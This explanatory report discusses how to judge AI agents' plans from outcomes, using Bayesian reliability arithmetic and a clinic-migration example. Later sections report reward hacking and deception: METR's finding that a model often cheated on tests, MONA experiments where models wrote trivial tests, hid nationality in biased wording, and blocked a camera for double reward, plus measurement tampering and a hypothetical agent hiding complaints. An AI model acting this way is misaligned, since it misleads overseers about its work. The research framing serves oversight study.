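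Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research in the field for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz thought their criticism was a fallacy, and that one can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are biased.

Outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when better evidence is missing. Suppose nobody knows whether the clinic's manager checked the connection log before approving the deletion. If 10 per cent of careless approvals and 2 per cent of careful ones end in failure, the failure multiplies the odds that the manager was careless by five. But if an investigator then finds out what was in the log and that the manager had read it, the failure adds no evidence about whether the approval was careless.

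An outcome should also change one's expectations of the next case when the odds aren't already known, as the two decks of cards show. A card from the mystery deck is evidence about the next draw, but a card from the ordinary deck is not, if somebody puts it back and shuffles. A death from an operation with a well-established death rate of 8 per cent is like a black card from the ordinary deck. Plans for moving clinics' records are more like the mystery deck, so the outcome of one should change what one expects of the next.

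### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If H is a hypothesis, E the evidence and ¬H the denial of H, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | ¬H) P(¬H)].

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Let H be "this type of plan is sound", and give it a probability of 0.90 before any runs. Sound plans show a failure in 2 per cent of runs, for example because of a power cut, and unsound ones in 30 per cent. After one failure, the probability that the type is sound is

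(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.048 ≈ 0.38.

Odds are often easier to work with. The starting odds are 9 to 1 that the type is sound. Each failure divides them by 0.30/0.02 = 15, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.98/0.70 = 1.4, so about eight clean runs offset one failure.

| Observations | Probability that the type of plan is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One clean run | 0.93 |
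| One failure | 0.38 |
| Ten clean runs | 0.996 |
| Ten clean runs and one failure | 0.95 |
| Ten apparently clean runs, if monitoring detects only a tenth of failures | 0.92 |

The last row matters most for plans like the clinic's. If monitoring detects a tenth of failures, sound plans *appear* to fail in 0.2 per cent of runs and unsound ones in 3 per cent. Ten apparently clean runs are then weaker evidence that a plan is sound than a single well-monitored clean run. A detected failure would still lower the probability that the plan is sound to 0.38, because 3 per cent is also 15 times 0.2 per cent.

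False alarms have the opposite effect. If good monitoring also records 5% of successful runs as failures, as a badly written test might, one recorded failure lowers the probability only to about 0.65.

The cause of a failure also affects how much it should count, because knowing the cause gives more specific evidence than knowing only that the plan failed. If an unlisted service causes 0.1 per cent of runs to fail when the plan is sound and 20 per cent when it is unsound, finding that such a service caused the failure lowers the probability that the plan was sound from 0.90 to about 0.04. A flood is equally likely whether or not the plan was sound, so finding that a flood caused the failure leaves the probability at 0.90.

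These calculations depend on accurate inputs. A starting figure of 0.90 is too high if it is the uncorrected rating of the best of a hundred plans. The example also assumes that there are only two types of plan, that their failure rates are known, and that the runs are independent.

### The rule of three

Some harms are so serious that the manager doesn't want to see even one, so the evidence that they are rare has to come from a record that contains none. The earlier calculation for 300 harmless trial runs works for any number of runs.

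If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The failure rate at which this chance is only 5 per cent satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

so that

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred clean runs give a bound of 1 per cent, and three thousand give 0.1 per cent. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

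The "95 per cent confidence" here means that if the true rate were above 1 per cent, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 per cent also depends on how plausible low rates were before the runs, so it need not be 95 per cent.

The runs must also be independent. Whether a forgotten service uses the database depends on the clinic, so thirty runs at one clinic test for this problem hardly better than one run does. If the 300 clean runs took place at only ten clinics, thirty at each, then *n* is 10, and we can rule out only that the problem exists at more than about 26 per cent of clinics. Poor monitoring also weakens the bound. If it catches only a tenth of failures, 300 apparently clean runs limit the true failure rate to about 10 per cent.

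### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to run one copy for more than 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before seeing a failure.

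Requirements as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours are more reasonable than they sound. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the developers would presumably want to change the software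 during that time.

Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the task by much, because testing finds the common faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

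Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program, whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A clinic might move its records once in ten years, but an agent could rehearse the move many times in a week. However, each rehearsal would need a realistic mock clinic, and testers would have to check whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the program.

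*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that a program's reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, which concern extreme requirements. If a manager would accept one harmful deletion in a thousand runs, 3,000 clean runs would be enough, and many companies could collect that many.

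### Combining prior assurance with clean runs

Starting with an open mind makes little difference to these limits. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior opinion about a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. In their model, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Judged only on its record, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a record of a billion failure-free hours. Any greater confidence has to come from prior knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such knowledge needs its own scientific basis.

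Conservative Bayesian inference lets an evaluator use prior knowledge without overstating it. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few evaluators could honestly supply. The conservative version requires only one or two such judgments and fills in the rest with whatever values give the worst result.

In one form, the evaluator gives a probability θ that plans of this type never fail under the intended conditions, perhaps because there is a proof that they work and its assumptions seem solid. Otherwise they fail at some unknown rate *p*. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next run fails is

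(1 − θ) *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The numerator is the probability of seeing *n* clean runs and then a failure, and the denominator is the probability of seeing the *n* clean runs. The evaluator doesn't know *p*, so uses the value that makes the result largest. Spreading the doubt over several values of *p* can't make the result larger. With the values of θ below, the worst *p* is a little over 1/*n*, because a much rarer fault would be unlikely to cause a failure on the next run, and a much more common one would probably have shown up already.

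| Prior probability that such plans never fail | Worst-case chance that the next run fails, with no runs yet | After 300 clean runs | After 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 810,000 |

For comparison, when an observer has no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that puts the chance of success after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 300 clean runs, the next run would fail with a probability of 1 in 302. A well-founded prior of 90 per cent lowers that probability by a factor of about 25. But if θ is zero, the worst-case formula reduces to *p*, and an observer who assumes the worst still expects near-certain failure however many clean runs there are.

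Checks before execution support θ, and observed results supply *n*. The answer is the chance of failure given the evaluator's evidence, not the real failure rate, which nobody knows. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also draws this distinction for safety-critical systems.

The weak point is θ. To give 90 per cent to "plans like this never fail", the clinic's evaluator would have needed good reasons to think that *no* clinic in the group had a forgotten service, and a review based on an incomplete list doesn't provide any. If the 90 per cent was already based on a good record, including the clean runs from that record in *n* would also count the same evidence twice.

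### Looking at the record after every run

The rule of three assumes that someone sets the number of runs beforehand. People who monitor a working agent are more likely to check the results every day and stop when they are satisfied. If a manager restarts the count after each failure and waits for 300 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time will eventually pass, after about 1,900 runs on average.

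The manager could use an e-value instead, which is a measure of evidence that remains valid however often one looks at it. It works like a gambler's money. To test the hypothesis that the agent fails in at least 1 per cent of runs, the manager starts with a stake of 1 and bets against it. After a clean run, the stake is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. After a failure, it shrinks to 0.002/0.01, or a fifth, of its size. If the agent really fails in 1 per cent of runs, the average multiplier is

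0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

and if the agent fails more often, the average is lower. So as long as the hypothesis is true, the manager can't expect to make money. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The manager can therefore look after every run, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly.

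With these bets, it takes 373 clean runs to reach 20, and every failure adds another 200. A manager who bet everything on there being no failures would need 299 clean runs, almost exactly what the rule of three gives. But a single failure would then reduce the stake to zero and end the test.

The same method can also warn that a type of plan fails too often. To test whether it fails in at most 2 per cent of runs, the manager can bet on the 30 per cent failure rate of unsound plans from the earlier example. Each failure then multiplies the stake by 15, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.71. If the first run fails, a second failure within the next eight runs is enough to take the stake past 20.

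### New tasks, models and environments

All these methods rely on past runs being representative of future ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure the difference between two environments that would let testers apply a result from one to the other.

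Even a small share of new kinds of task can make the bound from the rule of three much too low. If one future task in ten is of a kind that never came up in the 300 clean runs, those runs put no limit on the failure rate for those tasks. The overall bound then rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

A new version of the model raises the same problem, and it may be hard to tell how much it differs from the old one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long period without failures afterwards. They also knew of no good measure of how similar two programs are. An agent can also change without a new model, as when Zhang and colleagues added written "skills".

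The evaluator can allow for this in the Bayesian calculation by giving it a probability. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an update has made the earlier record irrelevant, the probability of soundness drops from 0.996 to 0.8 × 0.996 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.98. Without such an allowance, 50 clean runs with the old model would keep the calculated probability above 0.99 even after five failures in a row with the new one, though a sensible manager would have stopped the agent by then.

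In conservative Bayesian inference, a relevant change resets *n*, the count of clean runs, to zero. Even if θ is still 90 per cent, the worst-case chance of failure rises from 1 in 7,600 back to 1 in 10. The evaluator must also ask whether the reasons for θ still apply. A proof about a workflow may still hold after a change of model, but not after a change in what is connected to the database.

The warning based on e-values can miss a change for much the same reason as the simple Bayesian calculation. Fifty clean runs shrink the manager's stake to about one twenty-millionth, and it would then take eight failures in a row for the stake to reach 20. The manager can avoid this by holding some money back, for example by dividing the original stake into ten parts and starting to bet with a fresh one after every update. Two failures in a row immediately after an update would then raise the alarm,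 and the chance of ever raising a false alarm would still be at most 5 per cent.

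## When consequences mislead or arrive too late

Bayes' rule and the rule of three show how much the clinic's manager can learn from results, but only if somebody sees the results accurately and in time. An agent can sometimes affect the record of its own results. Suppose the manager judges the move by the number of complaints, and the agent also sorts the clinic's email. A week without complaints could mean that patients are satisfied, or that the agent has filed their messages where nobody reads them.

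### Two vaults that look the same on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of these plans have good results, but others only interfere with the cameras. To predict the pictures correctly, the model may have to represent the interference internally, even though the pictures don't show it. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and ask how developers could train the model to report it.

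They published the report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose standard example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In ARC's *ELK prize results*, which discusses a contest for solutions, the diamond is safe in one world. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. If C stands for what the camera shows, then

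C(diamond safe) = C(diamond stolen).

Any test that uses only the picture must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. A sharper picture or a more careful reviewer wouldn't help, because the missing information has to come from somewhere else.

One possible source is the prediction model itself. Developers could train a second program, a "reporter", to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the model represents about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and the developers have no correct answers to train on in those cases.

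ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. In its later work, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC tries to distinguish cases where the model predicts that a diamond will stay in a vault from cases where it predicts only that the diamond will appear to stay there.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then applied linear probes, which are simple statistical tests, to the models' internal activity. The probes usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This gives some reason to hope that the right answer can be recovered from a model that doesn't state it, but the researchers had planted simple errors and already knew the right answers.

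An evaluator can also reserve a sensor that the planning program never uses. Plans then aren't selected for the readings they produce on that sensor, although one might still produce a misleading reading by chance. For example, the clinic's manager could phone 20 patients picked at random and ask whether they got their reminders. If a tenth of all patients had received none, the calls would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reaching at least one of them. This works only as long as the agent can't influence the calls and doesn't choose plans based on their results.

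### Several measurements that agree

Even several measurements can mislead if an agent interferes with all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem and defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating multiple measurements to make a result look good when it isn't. In one of the paper's four datasets, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit for a company. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the company's transactions. In some stories, the AI system deceives the auditor instead of making the money.

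Three agreeing measurements are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of the auditor's three checks would wrongly show a profit in 10 per cent of failures. If those errors are independent, all three checks will be wrong in one failure out of a thousand. But if a single deception defeats all three, they will all be wrong whenever it occurs.

Roger and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing any examples of known tampering. They gave it a "trusted" set of examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an "untrusted" set, in which they sometimes didn't. Developers might have such a trusted set if an agent learned first by imitating people, whose actions the developers understand, and only later from its own results. In another of the datasets, a simulation of the diamond in the vault,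 40 per cent of the untrusted training examples were real successes and 10 per cent were fake ones, so one in five of the examples in which every measurement indicated success was fake.

The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. They wrote the tampering into the examples themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper, so the results don't show how well the methods would work against an agent that was learning to evade them.

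### One model with three scores

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task had ruled out. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

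| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade, including by cheating. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR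 says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

These are only the attempts that METR noticed. METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more worrying tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

Bayes' rule supports at least part of this seemingly paradoxical claim. Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an agent behaves well, a 10 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 10 per cent chance that it misbehaves without leaving a trace. A long clean record rules out open misbehaviour. But good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour produce the same record, so good behaviour remains eight times as likely as hidden misbehaviour. The probability that the agent behaves well can't rise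 above 8/9, or about 89 per cent, however long the record grows. Raising it further would require a different kind of evidence, and METR says that getting it would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Training an agent on foresight

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions, and training reinforces the ones that lead to high reward. If the reward doesn't quite match what the developers want, the agent may learn to earn it in ways they would reject, which is known as reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as writing an easy test and then passing it.

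Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA, which is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term, so that training maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. An agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from a step that quietly makes a later reward easier to earn, because training never credits the later reward to the earlier step.

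Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on those tests.

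The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model did not mention nationality, but it learned to describe identical finances more or less favourably depending on where the applicant came from. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, this model's performance fell sharply. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

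In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still avoided mentioning it. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the model to conceal nationality. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before training.

The third experiment was a simple computer game in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view, pushed in two blocks and collected the reward twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but there was still a planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

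A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Rejecting such moves in Go would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward is less exact, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may only exploit a flaw in the reward.

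MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests, or remove the incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. METR's later results with GPT-5.6 Sol show that cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. But METR detected much of it, so the results don't clearly overturn that advice.

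### Outcomes for assessment and outcomes for training

MONA withholds later outcomes from the agent's training, but people can still look at them. The clinic's manager could respond to the missing reminders by correcting the list of services, warning the patients, lowering the estimate of how often such plans work, or no longer using the agent. These responses change what people believe and do. If the developers also turn the outcome into a reward, they change the agent, which may learn to produce the desired measurement without the result it is meant to indicate.

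The same is true of a monitor that looks for bad behaviour. If developers train an agent to avoid the monitor's alarms, the agent may stop the behaviour, or it may learn to continue in ways the monitor can't detect, leaving the developers unaware of it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to weak antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. METR praised OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, since such training could pressure the models to conceal their intentions.

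Outcomes can also get back into training through the overseer. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used the rewritten application to make the decision. The model being trained soon learned to pass on the applicant's nationality again, even though it was still trained to look only one step ahead. Asking outside experts or a prediction market to predict an action's value could cause a similar problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price without reporting the problem.

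Assessing agents can have some of the same effect as training them. A manager who tries ten agents and keeps the one with the fewest complaints is selecting for whatever keeps complaints low, which may be hiding them. One such choice has a much weaker effect than thousands of training updates, but the effect builds up if the manager chooses this way every month.

There is also a case for training on outcomes, because overseers can be wrong about what will be useful and can only learn this from results. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and others to show overseers the simulated consequences of a model's answer before they rate it, so that they don't reward flattery. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to rely on the overseer's foresight and address flattery by other means, but their three experiments don't compare the two approaches. Outcomes seem fairly safe to train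 on when the agent can't influence the measurement and the measurement captures what people want, as with winning at Go. A count of complaints at a clinic meets neither condition.

### Where trial and error fails

Even an accurate record is of limited use if it arrives after the damage. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this process works for advanced AI, people will probably survive, because they will notice problems and correct them. It concludes that the greatest danger is in situations where the process fails, and that people concerned about AI should concentrate on those.

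The best-known ways for it to break down are a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities and a system that behaves well only to deceive people. Wentworth adds several more ordinary ones:

- *People reward the absence of visible problems.* A software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently instead.
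- *Nobody knows what to look for.* Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds that it works perfectly. It never occurs to them to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb.
- *The harm appears slowly.* Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly. No short laboratory test would have revealed what decades of use would do to people's health.
- *The goal is hard to measure.* One can find out by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should.

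Wentworth was mainly criticising reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. He thought this worked like the executive's bonuses, because it removes the problems raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.

Leaded petrol supports a slightly different conclusion from the one he drew: a prior check could have revealed the danger long before the health records did. Trial and error did fail, but people already knew that lead was poisonous, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that the inventors knew of the harm. In the fusion example, too, one question asked beforehand would have been enough. Slow feedback makes thinking about a plan in advance more important, but not always harder.

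Other commenters questioned Wentworth's division of the future into cases where trial and error works and cases where it fails. They argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and might fix enough to change the outcome. Wentworth replied that companies would fix the easily noticed problems anyway because their customers complain, and that additional research on human feedback would very rarely change the outcome. He agreed with another commenter that the real danger was irreversible catastrophe rather than a sudden jump in abilities, since people can run out of attempts even when progress is slow. Even if the dangerous step allows only one try, people can learn a great deal from failures before it.

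Max Harms gave a longer reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms has proposed training AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they help people to correct them or shut them down. He imagines a very cautious team that starts with a system of roughly human ability, already fairly corrigible, and improves it step by step. He gives a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in abilities would ruin the project, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

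0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11.

Harms and Wentworth therefore agree that the strategy would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance. Harms compares the team's tests to algebra exams. A student who passes one may have cheated or memorised a trick, but passing each harder and more closely supervised exam is further evidence that the student understands algebra. Wentworth replies that training can select only for answers that *look* like the product of honest self-examination. In his experience, people who measure a proxy usually misunderstand how it relates to the thing they care about, and might as well toss a coin to decide which way to change their minds.

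Wentworth's answer seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because people can sometimes check a substitute against the real thing. The clinic's manager could compare the number of complaints with what patients say on the telephone, and soon learn whether complaints were a good guide. But nobody has a similar way to check what an advanced AI system is trying to do, so his warning is much harder to dismiss for such a system.

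### The value of being able to stop

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone and people might later learn more about the area's worth. They showed that even someone who cares only about expected value should count the lost chance to decide later against developing now. The benefit of keeping that chance is a form of option value.

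The same reasoning applies to an agent's plan. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being good, in which case it gains 10, and a 10 per cent chance of being bad, in which case it loses 100. Running the whole plan at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Not running it is worth 0, so the manager should reject it. But suppose the agent can first carry out a small part of the plan. If the plan is bad, this first stage reveals the problem 80 per cent of the time, and the manager stops with a loss of only 5. If the plan is good, the delay costs 1. The staged plan is worth

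0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × [0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−100)] = 8.1 − 2.4 = 5.7.

The steps and odds are the same as before, but the manager can now stop after seeing the result of the first stage. If the manager had to continue regardless of the result, the first stage would only add a delay, and the plan would be worth −1.9.

If the first stage reveals a bad plan with probability *d*, the staged plan is worth 9.5*d* − 1.9.

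| Chance that the first stage reveals a bad plan | Value of the staged plan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.70 | Run it in stages |
| 50% | 2.85 | Run it in stages |
| 20% | 0 | Either run it in stages or don't run it |
| 10% | −0.95 | Don't run it |

Both limits on learning from results make *d* smaller. A bad plan may get through if the agent recognises the first stage as a test or can influence how people measure its results. It may also get through if the harm appears late. If the clinic disconnected its old database for a week, patients would miss their reminders within days. But a service that uses the database one day a year, perhaps for an annual report, has about a 2 per cent chance of needing it in that week. Delay also increases the damage. If an agent moves ten clinics a week and a fault takes eight weeks to show, 80 clinics will have it by the time anybody knows.

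Instead of waiting to learn, as Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker does, this manager learns by acting on a small scale. Merely postponing the plan would help only if information were going to arrive anyway, for instance because another clinic was about to try the same move.

### Which plans need stronger assurance beforehand

If results will come too late to help, the manager has to rely on earlier checks. Let *q* be the probability, after those checks, that the plan is bad. The next table shows how low *q* must be for running the plan to be better than rejecting it, assuming the manager runs it at once or in stages, whichever is better. The other figures are the same as in the example.

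| Loss if a bad plan runs in full | Chance that the first stage reveals a bad plan | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 27% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.45% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

A plan with a one in four chance of being bad is still worth trying if the first stage is good and the loss would be moderate. If the first stage is poor and the loss would be very large, the chance has to be below about one in a thousand. Clean trial runs alone can seldom show that the chance is that low, so the evaluator would usually need other evidence, such as a proof about the dangerous step or a thorough search for what the plan might affect.

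Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* similarly calls for closer monitoring when the stakes are higher, when actions are harder to undo, and when the agent has more freedom to choose tools and remember past sessions. It lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Zhu and Cai would give an agent wider powers only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. These rules fit the calculation, but people have to detect a mistake while they can still recover from it. Detecting a mistaken payment quickly is of little use if nobody can get the money back, and the clinic can't restore its records from a backup it deleted before anyone discovered the mistake.

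When a plan fails this test, the evaluator can often ask for a better plan instead of more evidence. In the example, suppose keeping a backup lowers the value of either outcome by 1 but reduces the loss from a bad plan from 100 to 10. Running the plan at once is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11), or 7, more than the first stage achieved. However, a backup only restores records, so it wouldn't help with missed appointments.

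## Keeping one assessment from before execution to after it

The clinic's manager approved the plan because it looked fine. When the reminders stopped, nobody could tell which part of that judgment had been wrong, because the manager hadn't broken it into specific claims. A more useful approval would have been a document listing what had to be true for the plan to work, what somebody should therefore see and by when, and what to do if they saw something else. The manager could have used it to decide whether to run the plan, then compared it line by line with what happened.

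### PLANEX and a game-playing agent

In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described PLANEX, a program that monitored the plans of Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. For each point in a plan, PLANEX had a list of everything that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed.

One can draw up such lists for the clinic by working backwards. Just before the deletion, the new system must hold the records and no service may use the old database. One step earlier, before the switch, the booking page still uses the old database, but the switch will end that. The switch doesn't affect other services, so the list for this point must include "no service except the booking page uses the old database". The list for the start of the plan needs the same entry.

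After each action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions all held, and continued from there. The robot could skip a push if a box was already in the right place, or repeat a move if its wheels had slipped. If no point's conditions all held, it needed a new plan. But PLANEX checked these conditions against the robot's own model of the rooms, which could be wrong. Similarly, an agent that looked up the clinic's other services in the manager's list would have found none at every step.

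Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a recent system that compares its predictions with the real environment. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. (It has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.) The system works like this:

1. A language model writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond to each action.
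2. A verifier tests whether the program reproduces every screen seen so far.
3. The agent uses the program to look for a sequence of actions that wins.
4. A plan executor carries out the sequence in the real game. After each step it compares the predicted screen with the actual one, and it stops at the first difference and saves both for the agent to study.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games. It averaged 58.1 per cent on the benchmark's official score, which depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. With GPT-5.4, it completely solved 8 games and averaged 41.3 per cent. Each figure comes from one attempt per game, and Rodionov warns that results varied a lot between attempts. The scores also don't show how much the plan executor helped, because Rodionov has not yet published a clean comparison with simpler versions and the agent could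 bypass the executor by sending actions straight to the game.

In one game, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions without finishing the first level, although GPT-5.4 had solved four of the six levels. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model of the game too early, then keeps adjusting it after each mismatch instead of looking for a different one. Several models can fit all the screens seen so far, so he suggests keeping rival models and choosing actions whose results would tell them apart.

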